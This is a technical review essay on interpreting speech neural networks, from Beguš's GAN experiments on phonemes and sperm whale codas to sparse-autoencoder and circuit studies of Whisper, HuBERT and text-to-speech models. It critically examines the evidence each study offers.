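A slide in Beguš and Zhou's talk calls speech "more interpretable than vision". The abstract of another talk, Beguš's *Interpreting internal representations of deep convolutional neural networks trained on raw speech*, gives two reasons: people often understand the dependencies in speech better than those in images, and data on how people acquire speech are fairly easy to get.

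There is a good case for images, too. Image generators are far smaller than language models of comparable ability, so the step from a toy model to one that people use is shorter. But Beguš and Zhou concede that most speech products don't use generators like theirs. Some image networks also have exact right answers, whereas nobody knows the ideal probability for the next word in language modelling. For example, if a researcher builds a scene in 3D software and trains a network to draw it, the software can supply the correct colour for any point of view.

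That last point counts against text more than against speech, since a network that learns to reproduce a recording also has an exact right answer. Much of the disagreement over whether to use speech or images is about the value of having names for features. A phonetician has a term for most of what matters in a syllable, while someone looking at a generated picture of a forest notices many regularities in the light and texture but can't name most of them. Beguš favours speech because the names exist. Some people who favour images prefer not to have them, because they expect language models to be full of useful features that nobody has named and want practice with those. Names help a researcher check a method against known answers, but are less useful for learning how to recognise an unfamiliar feature.

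Images may also seem easier to interpret than they are. People are very good at reading flat pictures, so when a researcher generates a picture that strongly activates some unit and it looks like a dog's ear, the viewer's visual system has done much of the interpreting. This method could stop working for networks whose features don't match human vision.

Beguš and Zhou quote earlier work by Muckenhirn and colleagues, who found waveforms hard to interpret because they lack the visual cues of images. Beguš and Zhou respond by averaging the activations across all the channels in a layer, which gives a single curve that lines up in time with the output. They can measure the curve's pitch and loudness with ordinary phonetic tools, so they rely less on a viewer's impression. But they also found that individual channels were "highly sporadic", and that one channel could encode different properties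 in different outputs, so a readable average doesn't mean the channels are readable. This evidence doesn't establish "more interpretable than vision" as a general claim about the insides of networks.

### Three meanings of "starting point"

People can mean different things when they recommend starting with phonemes. Olah gives several reasons for newcomers to study individual features and circuits, mostly with image networks in mind. He says the work is a natural way into the field and keeps researchers from describing things that don't correspond to anything in the network. He adds that the same features often recur in many networks, so understanding one helps researchers begin to study future models. The same distinctions apply to speech.

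Phonemes are easy to justify as a way to learn interpretability. A student can train a network on a few hundred recordings, find a variable that seems to control the [s], change it and listen to the result. Small data sets and measurable outputs are enough for this exercise. The student learns how to run an intervention and how easily a label can mislead, even if no other network stores [s] in the same way.

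Testing methods on phonemes also requires ground truth. Suppose a researcher has shown by intervention that a speech recogniser uses voicing, and then trains a sparse autoencoder on its activations. If the autoencoder mixes up voicing and loudness on recordings where the two vary independently, something is wrong with the autoencoder, regardless of how language models work. Researchers would then have little reason to trust the method in cases where they don't know the answer. They would learn less from a success, because a method that works on voicing could still fail on something more abstract and would have to be tested there too.

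Only the third use, as a source of findings about large models, requires the sixth premise. Someone who concludes from Beguš's network that large models also store categories in single variables is assuming that the finding carries over. Olah's claim that features recur across networks would support this assumption if it held between a speech generator and a language model, but those differ much more than two image classifiers do. Beguš makes the more modest claim that his results have general implications for how networks of his type turn continuous speech into discrete units.

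### Christiano's case for tiny parts

Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, defends small-scale work on different grounds. In *Comments on OpenPhil’s Interpretability RFP*, his 2021 response to Olah's call, he says that researchers should try to understand tiny parts of networks in great detail, without worrying much about whether their methods scale. He thinks the field has hardly any good explanations, though it has enough ways to scale them up.

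He gives three reasons for not worrying. If nothing better turns up, researchers could probably automate the steps a person takes to understand part of a network, efficiently enough to apply them to the largest models. Each successful explanation should also teach researchers more about how networks are organised, which may lead to a faster method. And he doubts that computing power would be the obstacle. If it were, he would expect interpretability to be one of the easier parts of machine learning and to progress very fast.

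Christiano wants a demanding test of understanding, in which researchers replace part of a network with an algorithm they wrote themselves and check that the network works as well as before. His main example is a set of curve-detecting units in an image network. When researchers set those units to zero, accuracy fell by 3.3%, and a handwritten replacement recovered about half of the loss. He thought this promising but preliminary, and he suspected that curve detectors might be among the easiest units to explain. He suggested completing this work on the same curve detectors as a first project for a newcomer.

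None of this is quite an argument for phonemes, because a tiny part of a network can belong to a large model that learned from rich data, as the curve detectors did, whereas Beguš restricts the inputs. Christiano doubts the value of very simple domains. He worries that a project on a network that reads handwritten digits might turn into an exercise in what it means to "understand" a linear regression. He also expects many units to involve unfamiliar concepts, which a list of phonetic features wouldn't cover. He is somewhat more excited about large language models, since they seem more likely to resemble the systems he worries about. But he fears moving to them too early, because as models grow, their easiest parts get easier to explain while their hardest parts get harder.

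Christiano's advice would fit a study of how a speech recogniser in everyday use distinguishes /b/ from /p/, if the researchers could write a replacement for the part they claimed to understand. Beguš's interventions show that certain variables control certain sounds, but he didn't replace the part of the network that turns those variables into sound.

Christiano also says he would change his mind, and want researchers to concentrate on scale, if they had explained many small circuits and the work wasn't getting easier or teaching them anything general. ARC's later trouble with the 432-weight network in AlgZoo, after its progress on two smaller ones, is a small warning that this could happen.

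## What small speech generators learned

Beguš's speech generators are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which two networks train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into sound. The discriminator scores real recordings and generated sounds for realism. Training changes the discriminator's weights so that recordings score higher than generated sounds, and the generator's weights so that its sounds score higher.

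The design he used, WaveGAN, produces a sound in three steps:

1. A computer draws 100 latent variables at random, each between −1 and 1.
2. A fully connected layer, which has a weight from every latent variable to every one of its outputs, turns them into a grid with 16 time steps and 1,024 channels. Each channel is a row of activations running through time.
3. Five convolutional layers stretch the grid. A convolutional layer slides the same small set of weights along the time axis, so it treats the start and the end of a sound alike. Each layer has four times as many time steps as the one before. The last has 16,384, which make up 1.024 seconds of audio.

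### Aspiration after [s]

For the "pit" and "spit" experiment, Beguš cut clips from TIMIT, a set of recordings of 630 Americans reading sentences aloud. Each clip contained a p, t or k and the following vowel, and 533 of the 5,463 clips also had an [s] before the consonant. He stopped training after 12,255 steps, when the outputs first became clear enough to measure.

Among 2,000 generated sounds, 156 had an [s] followed by a stop. Beguš measured voice onset time in all of these and in 158 sounds without an [s]. In the TIMIT clips, this delay is on average 32 milliseconds longer without [s]. In the generated sounds, the difference was 23 milliseconds, so the network had learned the direction of the rule but made the difference too small. The 12% error rate counts the 19 of the 156 sounds in which the delay was longer than in any training clip with [s]. The longest was 109 milliseconds, compared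 with 65 in the clips. This is a high threshold for an error, because a delay of 60 milliseconds is already typical of "pit" but would not count.

The network also produced sequences that never occur in the clips, such as an [s] directly before a vowel, or two stops in a row. Beguš takes these as evidence that the network recombines sounds and hasn't memorised its data. Memorisation looks unlikely, but such sequences turned up only about twice in 3,000 sounds. Among thousands of slightly noisy sounds, a few will probably resemble some other short sequence by accident.

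*Deep Sound Change* (Beguš, 2020) used the same network to study how such errors build up. After the first network, Beguš trained three more, each only on sounds from the one before. The networks gradually lost the difference in aspiration. About nine in ten training sounds have no [s], and Beguš thinks their long delays probably spread to the sounds with [s]. The first network evidently learned the rule too weakly for the later ones to keep it, though he also stopped training every network early, which added noise each time.

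### Finding the variables behind [s]

To find out which latent variables control [s], Beguš generated 3,800 sounds and labelled each one by hand. He found an [s] in 271 of them. He then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the label from the latent variables:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*z*₁ + *b*₂*z*₂ + … + *b*₁₀₀*z*₁₀₀

Here *p* is the probability of an [s], the *z*'s are the latent variables, and the fitting procedure chooses the *b*'s. If a variable's *b* is far from zero, in either direction, that variable helps to predict [s]. Beguš also fitted versions that allow curved relationships, but most of the curves were nearly straight. The versions gave similar results, with seven variables predicting [s] clearly more strongly than the rest.

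He then set all seven variables to 1 or −1, whichever favoured [s], and 73 of 100 new sounds contained an [s] or something close to it, compared with the usual 7%. He also set 31 variables to 4.5 or −4.5, one at a time. Variables that ranked higher in the regression generally produced more [s], and several low-ranked ones left the rate close to 7%. Variable 11 could produce [s] almost by itself, but only at extreme values. Setting it to −15 produced [s] in 87 of 100 sounds, and setting it to −25 did so in 96.

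The fully connected layer partly explains why −25 gives something like speech, even though training never used values beyond 1. Šegedin and Beguš (2025), in *Exploring the Encoding of Linguistic Representations in the Fully-Connected Layer*, describe its output as a sum of 100 grids of weights, each multiplied by the value of one latent variable. If we change one variable and the grids have similar weights, the contributions of the 99 variables we leave alone partly cancel, and their sum is typically about 5.7 times as large as the contribution of a single variable set to 1. At 4.5, the variable we change contributes nearly as much as all the others together, and at 25 more than four times as much.

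But a variable can behave differently outside its training range. Beguš found two variables, numbers 41 and 98, that often produced [s] at extreme values but not between −1 and 1. He suspected that the [s] was a side effect of something else and left both variables out of the main analysis. Someone who had tested only extreme values would have counted them. The test with seven variables at 1 or −1 is better evidence of what the network normally does, even though its success rate is lower.

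Beguš next moved each of the seven variables from one extreme to the other in steps of 0.5, keeping the other 99 fixed. The [s] grew quieter relative to the vowel, almost linearly, until it disappeared. Beyond about 3.5 in either direction, its loudness hardly changed. As the [s] faded, aspiration often appeared after the stop, as the English rule predicts, so something like "spa" became "pa" with a puff of air. In some sounds, though, the hiss of the [s] gradually turned into the hiss of the aspiration, so the network could also have been changing one noise into a similar one rather than following the rule.

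At extreme values, the seven variables give the [s] different acoustic qualities, such as a higher or lower average frequency. TIMIT has hundreds of speakers whose [s] sounds differ, so several variables may be a reasonable way to describe [s] in those recordings. A linguist who expects one variable per phoneme could mistake this for disorder.

### Two variables that behave like a rule

The network trained on 270 invented words used one variable for the prefix. Beguš found another that controlled whether the first vowel after the prefix was a front vowel such as [i] or a back vowel such as [u]. In the invented language, the prefix vowel has to match that vowel, so it is [ɛ], as in "bed", before a front vowel and [ɔ], as in "thought", before a back one. This matching is called vowel harmony, and Beguš could test it directly using the two variables.

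He set the prefix variable to −2.5 and moved the vowel variable from −6 to 6 in steps of 1. He did this for 60 random settings of the other variables, which gave 780 sounds, 635 of them with a prefix. The stem vowel went from almost always front to almost always back, and in most cases the prefix vowel changed with it. Mismatches were more common in the middle of the range, where the stem vowel was neither clearly front nor clearly back.

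Beguš calls this an approximation of a rule. In the textbook version of the rule, the speaker checks the stem vowel and then sets the prefix vowel to match. The experiment doesn't show that the network does anything equivalent. A variable that made the whole word front or back would give the same results, with no information passing from the stem to the prefix. Some phonologists describe harmony this way, as a property of the whole word, so the network could have learned harmony under either description. To find out which mechanism it uses, a researcher could change the activations for the stem vowel in a later layer and see whether the prefix vowel changes to match.

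The network did learn general facts about the words. Beguš transcribed 200 of its outputs and could make out the structure of 187. Of these, 78 were combinations missing from the training data, yet all 187 followed the data's restrictions on where sounds can occur. None began with an m or n, for example. Even when the network got harmony wrong, the prefix had one of its two permitted vowels.

Beguš also generated a sound from the same latent values at several stages of training. One early output had a front prefix vowel before a back stem vowel, and a [z] where the invented language requires [s]. By 9,740 steps the prefix vowel had become a back vowel, and by 14,900 the [z] had become an [s]. This is a good way to watch a network learn, but he chose a few examples and didn't count how often corrections happen in this order.

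The network broke harmony much more often than it broke the rules about neighbouring sounds. Volunteers who learned the same words also made many harmony errors, even though they were told to learn which prefix goes with which word and were not told to learn anything about neighbouring sounds.

### Following a sound through the layers

These experiments connect a network's input numbers to the sound it produces. Beguš and Zhou examined the four layers in between, using the averaged curve described earlier for each layer. They changed a latent variable that controls [s] and looked for the part of each curve that rose or fell. Since everything else stayed the same, the variable must have caused the change. They used this method to compare vowels, the noise of [s] and the silence in a stop.

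*Interpreting intermediate convolutional layers in unsupervised acoustic word classification* (2021) applies the same averaging to networks that classify spoken words. A classifier takes sound as its input, so a researcher has no latent variable to adjust and can only edit the recording, which makes it harder to change one property without changing others.

The number of points in a curve also limits what it can show. For the same second of audio, the four layers have 64, 256, 1,024 and 4,096 time steps. A curve can't display a vibration faster than half its number of points per second, so the first can't show anything above about 31 hertz and the second can't show anything above 125. A woman's vocal cords typically vibrate about 200 times a second, so her pitch can appear as a wave only from the third layer onwards, even if the network has fixed it much earlier. The noise of an [s] is mostly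 above 4,000 hertz, which is too fast for any of the four curves, so an [s] can appear only as a rise or fall in overall activation. If pitch first appears in the third layer, the reason may be the network's design and not what it learned. An earlier layer could store pitch in another form, such as a channel that is active only for high voices, and the average might hide it.

### Copying and whole words

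Beguš's later designs add another network and a code. The generator receives the code along with its random numbers, and the added network predicts the code from the sound alone. Training rewards the generator when the prediction is correct. If the recordings contain nine words and the code has nine settings, giving each setting its own word is an easy way to make the codes recognisable. The networks do this without labels. In *Deep Sound Change*, Beguš reports that one of them, trained on "dark", "suit" and six other words, also produced "start", which was not one of its training words.

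Beguš used a network of this type to test copying. As Šegedin and Beguš describe the experiment, the training data contained plain words and words with a copied beginning, but some plain words had no copied version. The trained network could produce the missing copies. *A Technique for Isolating Lexically-Independent Phonetic Dependencies in Generative CNNs* (Šegedin, 2025) adds that Beguš obtained them by changing two variables together, one for copying and one for a sound that never appeared in a copied form in the training data. The network therefore hadn't just memorised a list of prefixes, though the copied piece was short.

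Šegedin and Beguš then asked whether such networks store each word as a single block or reuse parts. They trained one on nine words from TIMIT and examined the weights of its fully connected layer. Each setting of the code has its own grid of weights, with 16 columns for the 16 time steps. When they fed these grids one at a time directly into the convolutional layers, the network produced the matching word for all nine. The grids of the nine random variables with the largest weights produced no recognisable words. Unlike regression, this method didn't require generating and labelling thousands of sounds.

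They next searched each grid for a single column that produced a vowel and nothing else, and found 12, one for each vowel in the nine words. Columns for similar vowels had similar weights, even when they came from different words. The column for the first vowel of "greasy" resembled the one for "beer" but not the one for "wash". The second vowel of "carry" was an exception, but it also sounded less like the other vowels of its type. So the network reuses parts to some extent, although its training rewards it for making words easy to tell apart. This reuse makes some sense because every word goes through the same convolutional layers, and similar columns are a simple way to get similar sounds out of them.

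The vowel columns evidently carry some information about the sound before the vowel. When the researchers placed three copies of the column from "suit" side by side, the output began with an [s], as the word does. The same happened with the column for the second vowel of "greasy", which also follows an [s], and with every mixture of the two columns. The researchers then kept only 64 of the 1,024 channels on at a time. Some groups of channels produced only a vowel, some only hiss, and others both.

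This result makes it harder to label parts of a network. Each column clearly made a vowel when tested by itself, but that description was incomplete because testing a column in isolation hides the [s]. The researchers had used that same test to pick the columns, choosing ones that produced only a vowel. They note that the finding fits exemplar theories of speech.

### Sound patterns without words

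The fully connected layer ties sounds to particular positions in particular words, while the convolutional layers apply the same weights at every position. So Šegedin skipped the fully connected layer and fed random grids into the convolutional layers to look for sound patterns that don't depend on any word.

With the standard 1,024 channels, random grids gave almost nothing that sounded like speech, probably because a random grid of that size looks nothing like the grids the network processed in training. Šegedin therefore trained new networks with only 8 channels in that layer, less than 1% of the usual number of weights. Their ordinary outputs were still recognisable words, and random grids now gave strings of speech-like sounds that weren't words.

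He could then test whether the convolutional layers had learned a simple pattern. One network learned six words in which [s] never comes directly before a vowel, such as "scope" and "past". Another learned a set with "bossy", "sap" and "six" in place of three of those words. Šegedin measured the delay between the end of each [s] and the start of the next vowel. It was about 21 milliseconds longer in the first network. He found no significant difference between ordinary outputs and those from random grids, and concludes that the convolutional layers had learned the pattern independently of the words.

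The evidence is suggestive but thin. He trained only one 8-channel network on each set of words, and two networks could differ in this way because of their random starting weights. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't show that the fully connected layer plays no part. His best estimate was that skipping it reduced the effect by about a third, but the uncertainty was too large to distinguish this from zero. The speech also came from a text-to-speech system. Training ten networks on each set would be practical, at about five hours per network, and would show how much the result depends on chance.

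### Did simple data produce the tidy variables?

Beguš suggested that less variable data leads to "more rapid discretization", which might explain why one variable represented the prefix while seven represented the [s] from TIMIT. If he is right, the prefix may have needed only one variable partly because the data set was small and clean.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to test his suggestion. The prefix network trained for 20,990 steps and the [s] network for 12,255. The prefix network also went through each recording about 35 times as often, because it had so few. Beguš describes the [s] network as still learning gradually, so more training might have reduced its seven variables to fewer. "Rapid" is therefore hard to defend, since the tidier network trained for longer. The prefix is also much more common, appearing in 43% of the invented words, while [s] appears in 10% of the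 clips. Giving a property its own variable may be more useful when the property is common.

Evidence from other networks is mixed. Šegedin reports that Chen and Elsner found they could control how nasal a vowel sounded by changing two latent variables together. The one-word-per-code networks match codes to words neatly even on TIMIT, which has many speakers, but their training rewards that. Vowels don't have their own codes in those networks, and information about them is spread over many channels.

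A direct test would be easy. A researcher could record the same 270 words from one speaker and from 50 speakers, train several networks on each set with equal numbers of recordings and training steps, and count the variables that control the prefix. A count that rises with the number of speakers would support Beguš's explanation. Otherwise, training time or the type of property would be a better explanation. Until someone runs this test, the prefix variable is good evidence that such networks can store a category in one place, but weak evidence of how often they do.

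### Sperm whales

With speech, a linguist can check whether a variable controls something that matters to listeners. Beguš, Leban and Gero (2023), in *Approaching an unknown communication system by latent space exploration and causal inference*, applied the method to sperm whale communication, where nobody can yet make that check. Sperm whales exchange codas, patterned series of clicks lasting less than two seconds, which biologists sort into types by the number and timing of the clicks. There is evidence that codas signal identity, but little is known about what any particular coda means.

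The researchers trained a GAN on 2,209 codas of five common types. Its code had five parts, called bits, and again an added network had to recover the code from the sound. The code can hold little information, so the researchers reasoned that whatever the generator puts there must be important for producing convincing codas. Anything important for that may also be important to whales.

To find out what a bit controls, they drew 2,500 random settings of the other 95 latent variables. For each setting, they generated a coda with the bit at −1, then at a series of higher values up to 12.5, and a program counted the clicks. The average effect of setting the bit to *t* is

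(1/2,500) × Σ [*Y*ᵢ(*t*) − *Y*ᵢ(−1)]

where *Y*ᵢ(*t*) is the number of clicks for random setting *i*. In a drug trial, nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Here the researchers can generate the same coda at every dose, so they don't need to worry that the groups differ in some other way.

Within the training range, several bits affected the number of clicks. Beguš and colleagues report that at higher values the effects of the other bits levelled off and bit 1 stood out, so they propose that bit 1 encodes the number of clicks. Their own figures make this less clear. Above a value of 1, only bit 1 adds clicks, at about 0.08 per unit on average, but three of the other four bits remove clicks at about the same rate.

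Bit 1 also made the clicks closer together and more evenly spaced. Real codas with more clicks have both properties, but the training data had no codas with more than five clicks. The network even produced codas resembling a real nine-click type, much as a speech network might produce "start" after training on other words. Biologists could check this result against codas that weren't in the training data.

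The click-counting program may have contributed to this result. Outputs get noisier at extreme values, and when the program finds several possible sets of clicks, it chooses the most evenly spaced one. That could make codas look more regular as a bit's value increases. But the noise also rises for the other bits, and bit 2 didn't show the same consistent pattern, so the program probably isn't the whole explanation. A person could settle the question by marking the clicks in a sample of outputs without knowing the bit's value.

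The network also appeared to encode the average frequency and acoustic regularity of the sound itself. Some of the paper's findings match what biologists already suspected, and others are new. The researchers argue that the familiar findings make the new ones more credible, and they note that the same type of network recovers known structure from human speech. Testing the method first on speech, where the answers are known, is a sensible use of a simple domain.

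The evidence that a property encoded by the network means something to whales is much weaker. A generator has to imitate everything the discriminator can detect, including differences that come from a whale's size or its distance from the microphone. In a network trained on human speech, a variable for the speaker's sex would help with imitation but wouldn't help anyone understand the words. The method is also less open-ended than it sounds, because researchers have to choose which properties to measure and will miss any they don't think of.

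A later paper by other researchers, *Dual-Channel Contrastive Encoding of Sperm Whale Coda* (2026), describes vowel-like patterns in the frequency content of the clicks and presents a network that processes it separately from rhythm. One of the paper's aims is to find out which properties distinguish individual callers. If frequency content mainly identifies the caller, the GAN would have found a real property of codas that works more like a voice than a word. Biologists could test this by playing whales two codas with the same rhythm but different average frequencies and seeing whether the whales respond differently.

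## Phonemes inside large speech and text models

Beguš trained most of his generators on no more than a few thousand short clips. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper learned from 680,000 hours of recordings in many languages, and a text-only language model learns from no recordings at all. Most of the evidence so far shows only that phonemes are present in the activations of these large models. As with smaller networks, showing that a model uses a phoneme requires an intervention. Explaining the mechanism requires identifying the steps that lead from the input to the phoneme and from the phoneme to the output.

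### Phonemes in speech recognisers

*Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, a 2023 project from a training programme for AI safety researchers, examined the smallest version of Whisper, which has 39 million weights. The author ran 10,000 two-second clips through its encoder, the part that turns sound into activations, and listened to the moments that activated each unit most. Of the first 50 units in one layer, 37 seemed to respond to speech sounds such as "m", "p" or "st". Two responded to noise and one to a microphone turning on, and the author could not label the other ten.

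Some units looked more selective than they were when judged only by their strongest examples. At lower activations, a unit that had seemed to respond to a single sound turned out to respond to "sh", "ch" and "j", and another responded to both "c" and "g". The author counts these as units that respond to several things, which is correct if sounds are classified by phoneme. But a speaker makes "sh", "ch" and "j" in nearly the same place in the mouth, and a hard "c" differs from a hard "g" only in voicing, so each unit might track one phonetic feature that several phonemes share.

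The project didn't change any of these units to see whether the transcript changed, so it shows only that they contain information about phonemes. When the project replaced the encoder's output for part of a recording with its output for padding, the words spoken in that part disappeared from the transcript. Whisper evidently keeps information about a word at positions in the encoder's output close to when the word is spoken, but the experiment doesn't show what any single unit does.

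In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on every encoder layer of a larger Whisper model and of HuBERT, which learns from unlabelled English speech by predicting stretches hidden during training. Each SAE has 6,144 features, and about 50 are active in any 20-millisecond slice of sound.

They report that more than half of the features recur when they retrain the SAE from a different random start. Two features count as the same if they are active together in more than half of the slices where either is active. By this test, more than half recur only in HuBERT's later layers. On recorded speech, 7% of features recurred in layer 1, 29% in layer 4, 48% in layer 7, 70% in layer 10 and 51% in layer 12, the last. On everyday sounds, only 30% recurred in the last layer. A feature from an early layer may therefore depend heavily on the SAE's random starting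 weights.

Aparin and colleagues gave a feature a phoneme label if that phoneme was present in most of the slices where the feature was active. They counted a new slice as correct if at least one active feature had the right label. The last layer of Whisper scored 92% and that of HuBERT 89%. This scoring is generous, because if 50 active features each had one of 40 phoneme labels at random, at least one would match 72% of the time. The real rate for random labels should be lower, since many features get no label and the researchers ignored weak activations, but it is hard to say how good 92% is without measuring that rate.

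### How many features make an "A"?

Aparin and colleagues also say that erasing a concept requires removing only 19–27% of the features. These figures come from recordings of five people reading out letters of the alphabet. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise the vowel letters from the SAE features, then deleted the features that best distinguished "A", retraining the classifier as they went. After they had deleted 1,152 features, or 19%, the classifier could hardly recognise "A", but it still recognised the other vowels well until more than 27% were gone. This is some evidence that the SAE separates "A" from the other vowels.

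The figures depend heavily on the classifier. With a standard penalty on large weights, deleting 160 to 400 features had much the same effect. Aparin and colleagues prefer the version without the penalty because it is better at finding leftover information, though they concede that it was unstable because it had more features than recordings. When they instead started with no features and added the best ones first, one or two were enough to pick out a vowel. Information about "A" is therefore easy to find in one or two features but hard to remove completely, so a probe that succeeds with a single feature doesn't show that the network stores the sound only there.

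"A" is also an awkward choice of phoneme because, in most English accents, the letter's name glides from one vowel to another. The name of "U" is awkward too, since it starts with a consonant. The experiment ran only the classifier on the edited activations, not HuBERT itself, so it also shows that the information is present but not that HuBERT uses it.

In a different experiment, Aparin and colleagues did show that Whisper uses some of its SAE features to decide whether anyone is speaking, though they did not test whether it uses them to tell phonemes apart. Whisper calculates a probability that a recording contains no speech, and it sometimes mistakes noise for speech. The researchers found the 100 features that best predicted these mistakes and pushed each of them in the opposite direction while Whisper ran. Across three collections of non-speech sounds, the share that Whisper took for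 speech fell from 37% to 11%, while errors on real speech rose slightly, from 5.1% to 5.5% of words. Pushing the features three times as hard nearly eliminated the mistakes, but Whisper then got 98% of words wrong. A simpler method that needs no SAE only reduced the mistakes to about 22%.

### Ambiguous sounds and the rules of English

English words can begin with "tr" but not "tl", and "sl" but not "sr". When people hear a sound halfway between l and r, they tend to hear whichever the preceding consonant allows. *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models* (de Heer Kloots and Zuidema, 2024) adapted a classic experiment on this effect for Wav2Vec 2.0, another model that learns from unlabelled speech.

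They synthesised a series of sounds that changed from "lih" to "rih" in eleven steps, numbered 0 to 10, and made similar series with a t, s or v in front. They played these to a version of the model with extra training in transcription, and compared the probabilities it gave to the letters L and R. With no added consonant, the model switched from L to R at step 5. After t it switched at step 4, and after s at step 6. The model therefore favoured R for the step 5 sound after t, but L for the same sound after s.

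To find out where in the network this happens, they compared the activations for each ambiguous sound with those for a clear l and a clear r. If the distances to these are *d*ₗ and *d*ᵣ, the similarity to r is

*d*ₗ / (*d*ₗ + *d*ᵣ)

so 0.5 means that the sound is equally close to both. In the first of the model's 12 transformer layers, this value was about the same after t as after s. A difference appeared around the fourth layer and lasted until the output.

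The controls are good. A version of the model that had never learned to transcribe showed the same bias, but more weakly, so the model doesn't need spelling to learn it. An untrained network and one trained on sounds other than speech showed no clear bias, so the bias probably doesn't come from the network's design or from simple acoustic contrast between neighbouring sounds.

The transcribing model's output shifted when the researchers changed the preceding consonant, which shows that it uses the context. They didn't change anything in the fourth layer, where the bias becomes visible, so they don't know which components produce it. They tested only one pair of sounds, in two synthetic voices, and describe the experiment as exploratory.

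The same kinds of models also seem to represent phonetic features consistently across sounds. [b] differs from [p] in voicing, just as [d] differs from [t]. If voicing is a direction in the activations, subtracting the activations for [t] from those for [d] and adding those for [p] should give something close to those for [b]. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d] - [t] + [p]*, tested 236 such sets of four sounds in English recordings. They counted a set as a success if the predicted activations were closer to those for the target sound than a random other sound's were, though not as close as those from another recording of the target. The success rate was 94% for HuBERT, 92% for a related model called WavLM, and 61% for Wav2Vec 2.0, compared with 19% for a standard set of acoustic measurements.

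Beating a random other sound is an easy test. A harder one used recordings from 95 other languages, where about two-thirds of the sets contained a sound missing from the English recordings. All three models were trained only on English. WavLM still succeeded on 93%, but HuBERT fell to 45% and Wav2Vec 2.0 to 39%. The arithmetic in HuBERT may therefore depend partly on familiar sounds.

Choi and colleagues also added different amounts of the voicing direction to WavLM's activations. WavLM doesn't produce sound, so they trained a separate network to turn the altered activations into audio. The acoustic measure of voicing changed gradually, much as [s] faded in Beguš's generator. This shows that the direction contains information about voicing in a form that another network can use, but not that WavLM itself uses it.

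### When a circuit beats its own model

A circuit should bring researchers closer to a mechanism, because it consists of the model's own components. Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, searched for circuits in HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0 with an automatic method called DiscoGP. For phonemes, they used recordings of 20 English speakers saying syllables made of one consonant and one vowel. The search works as follows:

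1. The researchers attach a small classifier to the end of the model to name the vowel or the consonant.
2. They give every weight, and every connection between components, a switch. The switches start out adjustable between off and on, so that training can move them gradually.
3. Training adjusts the switches and leaves the model's weights alone. It rewards the part that stays on for giving the right answer, the part that is off for doing no better than guessing, and the whole arrangement for keeping as little as possible.

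The table gives the accuracy on new recordings, with 15 vowels or 24 consonants to choose from, and the size of the circuit in the trained model.

| | HuBERT, vowels | HuBERT, consonants | Wav2Vec 2.0, vowels | Wav2Vec 2.0, consonants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trained model | 79.8% | 78.2% | 55.3% | 48.1% |
| Circuit in the trained model | 89.2% | 79.4% | 85.6% | 81.2% |
| Circuit with a random, fixed classifier | 88.0% | 85.0% | 85.3% | 81.4% |
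| Circuit in an untrained model | 77.3% | 57.4% | 74.3% | 57.6% |
| Weights kept | 7.6% | 6.5% | 3.1% | 3.9% |
| Connections kept | 3.3% | 7.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |

The circuits are small and accurate. They score 11 to 24 percentage points higher in the trained models than in untrained ones, so the models learned something about these sounds that the search can recover. Wei and colleagues reasonably conclude that the search isn't just building classifiers out of noise.

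The search can find an accurate circuit even in an untrained model. A circuit from a Wav2Vec 2.0 with random weights identifies 74% of vowels correctly, while the full trained model identifies only 55%. Choosing which weights to keep is a form of training. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this when they explain why the circuits beat the full models. They say the switches that select weights add trainable variables, which let the search adapt the model much as fine-tuning would. They also suggest that removing weights may remove noise.

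Another possible reason Wav2Vec 2.0 gained so much more than HuBERT is where phonetic structure is clearest in each model. Choi and colleagues found that this was the middle of Wav2Vec 2.0 but the last layer of HuBERT. The classifier reads the last layer, so a search that switches off the right parts of Wav2Vec 2.0 could let information from the middle reach it. Someone could test this by attaching the classifier to a middle layer of the full model and measuring how much of the gap disappears.

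A circuit that is more accurate than the full model can't be a faithful account of how that model behaves. If the circuit is right on 86% of vowels and the full model on 55%, they must give different answers for at least 30% of the syllables. An explanation of the full model would also have to reproduce its mistakes. The researchers could measure how often the two agree, especially when the full model is wrong.

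The result with the random classifier is also hard to interpret. Wei and colleagues infer that the useful computation lies in the speech model, since the circuits work about as well with a classifier that has learned nothing. But a very flexible search would produce the same result. HuBERT was not trained to produce activations that suit a random classifier, so the switches must account for much of the match between them.

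Wei and colleagues think that circuits come closer than probes to showing what a model uses. Yet neither model names vowels in its ordinary work, which is to predict hidden stretches of speech. To test whether the original model uses the vowel circuit for that work, a researcher could switch the circuit off and see whether predictions get worse specifically for vowels. In another experiment, the researchers let attention heads take inputs from only the two most recent layers, and HuBERT still named 71% of consonants. It named only 8% when they put the same limit on the feed-forward layers, which process each moment of sound separately. This suggests that the later feed-forward layers need something directly from the early layers. It is still far from an explanation of how the circuits work, because a few percent of a model this size is millions of weights, and nobody has described what they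 do.

### A feature for /k/ in a text-to-speech model

Text-to-speech models work in the other direction. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues, 2026) studied CosyVoice3, in which a language model reads a text and produces 25 codes for each second of speech. Other networks turn these codes into sound. The researchers trained SAEs with 16,384 features on several layers of the language model.

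Some features respond to the text, some to the speech codes and some to both. At layer 12, 47% respond to both. By layer 20, only 4% do, and 74% respond mainly to speech. Layer 20 contains a feature for /k/, one for "ing" and one that responds to the sequence "ohl" in both writing and speech. The middle layers seem to connect text to sound and the later ones seem to determine the sound itself, although a list of what features respond to can't establish this.

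Google's Gemini model labelled the features from their strongest examples. Koriagin and colleagues then tested each label by having Gemini pick out weaker examples of the same feature from a mixture. The score is the chance that Gemini rates a real example above a false one, so guessing would give 0.5. On average, labels scored 0.92 for text features, 0.65 for speech features and 0.56 for mixed features. The /k/ feature got a perfect score, but most speech features are much harder to describe. The researchers warn that using Gemini for both jobs could inflate the scores, because it may make the same mistake twice.

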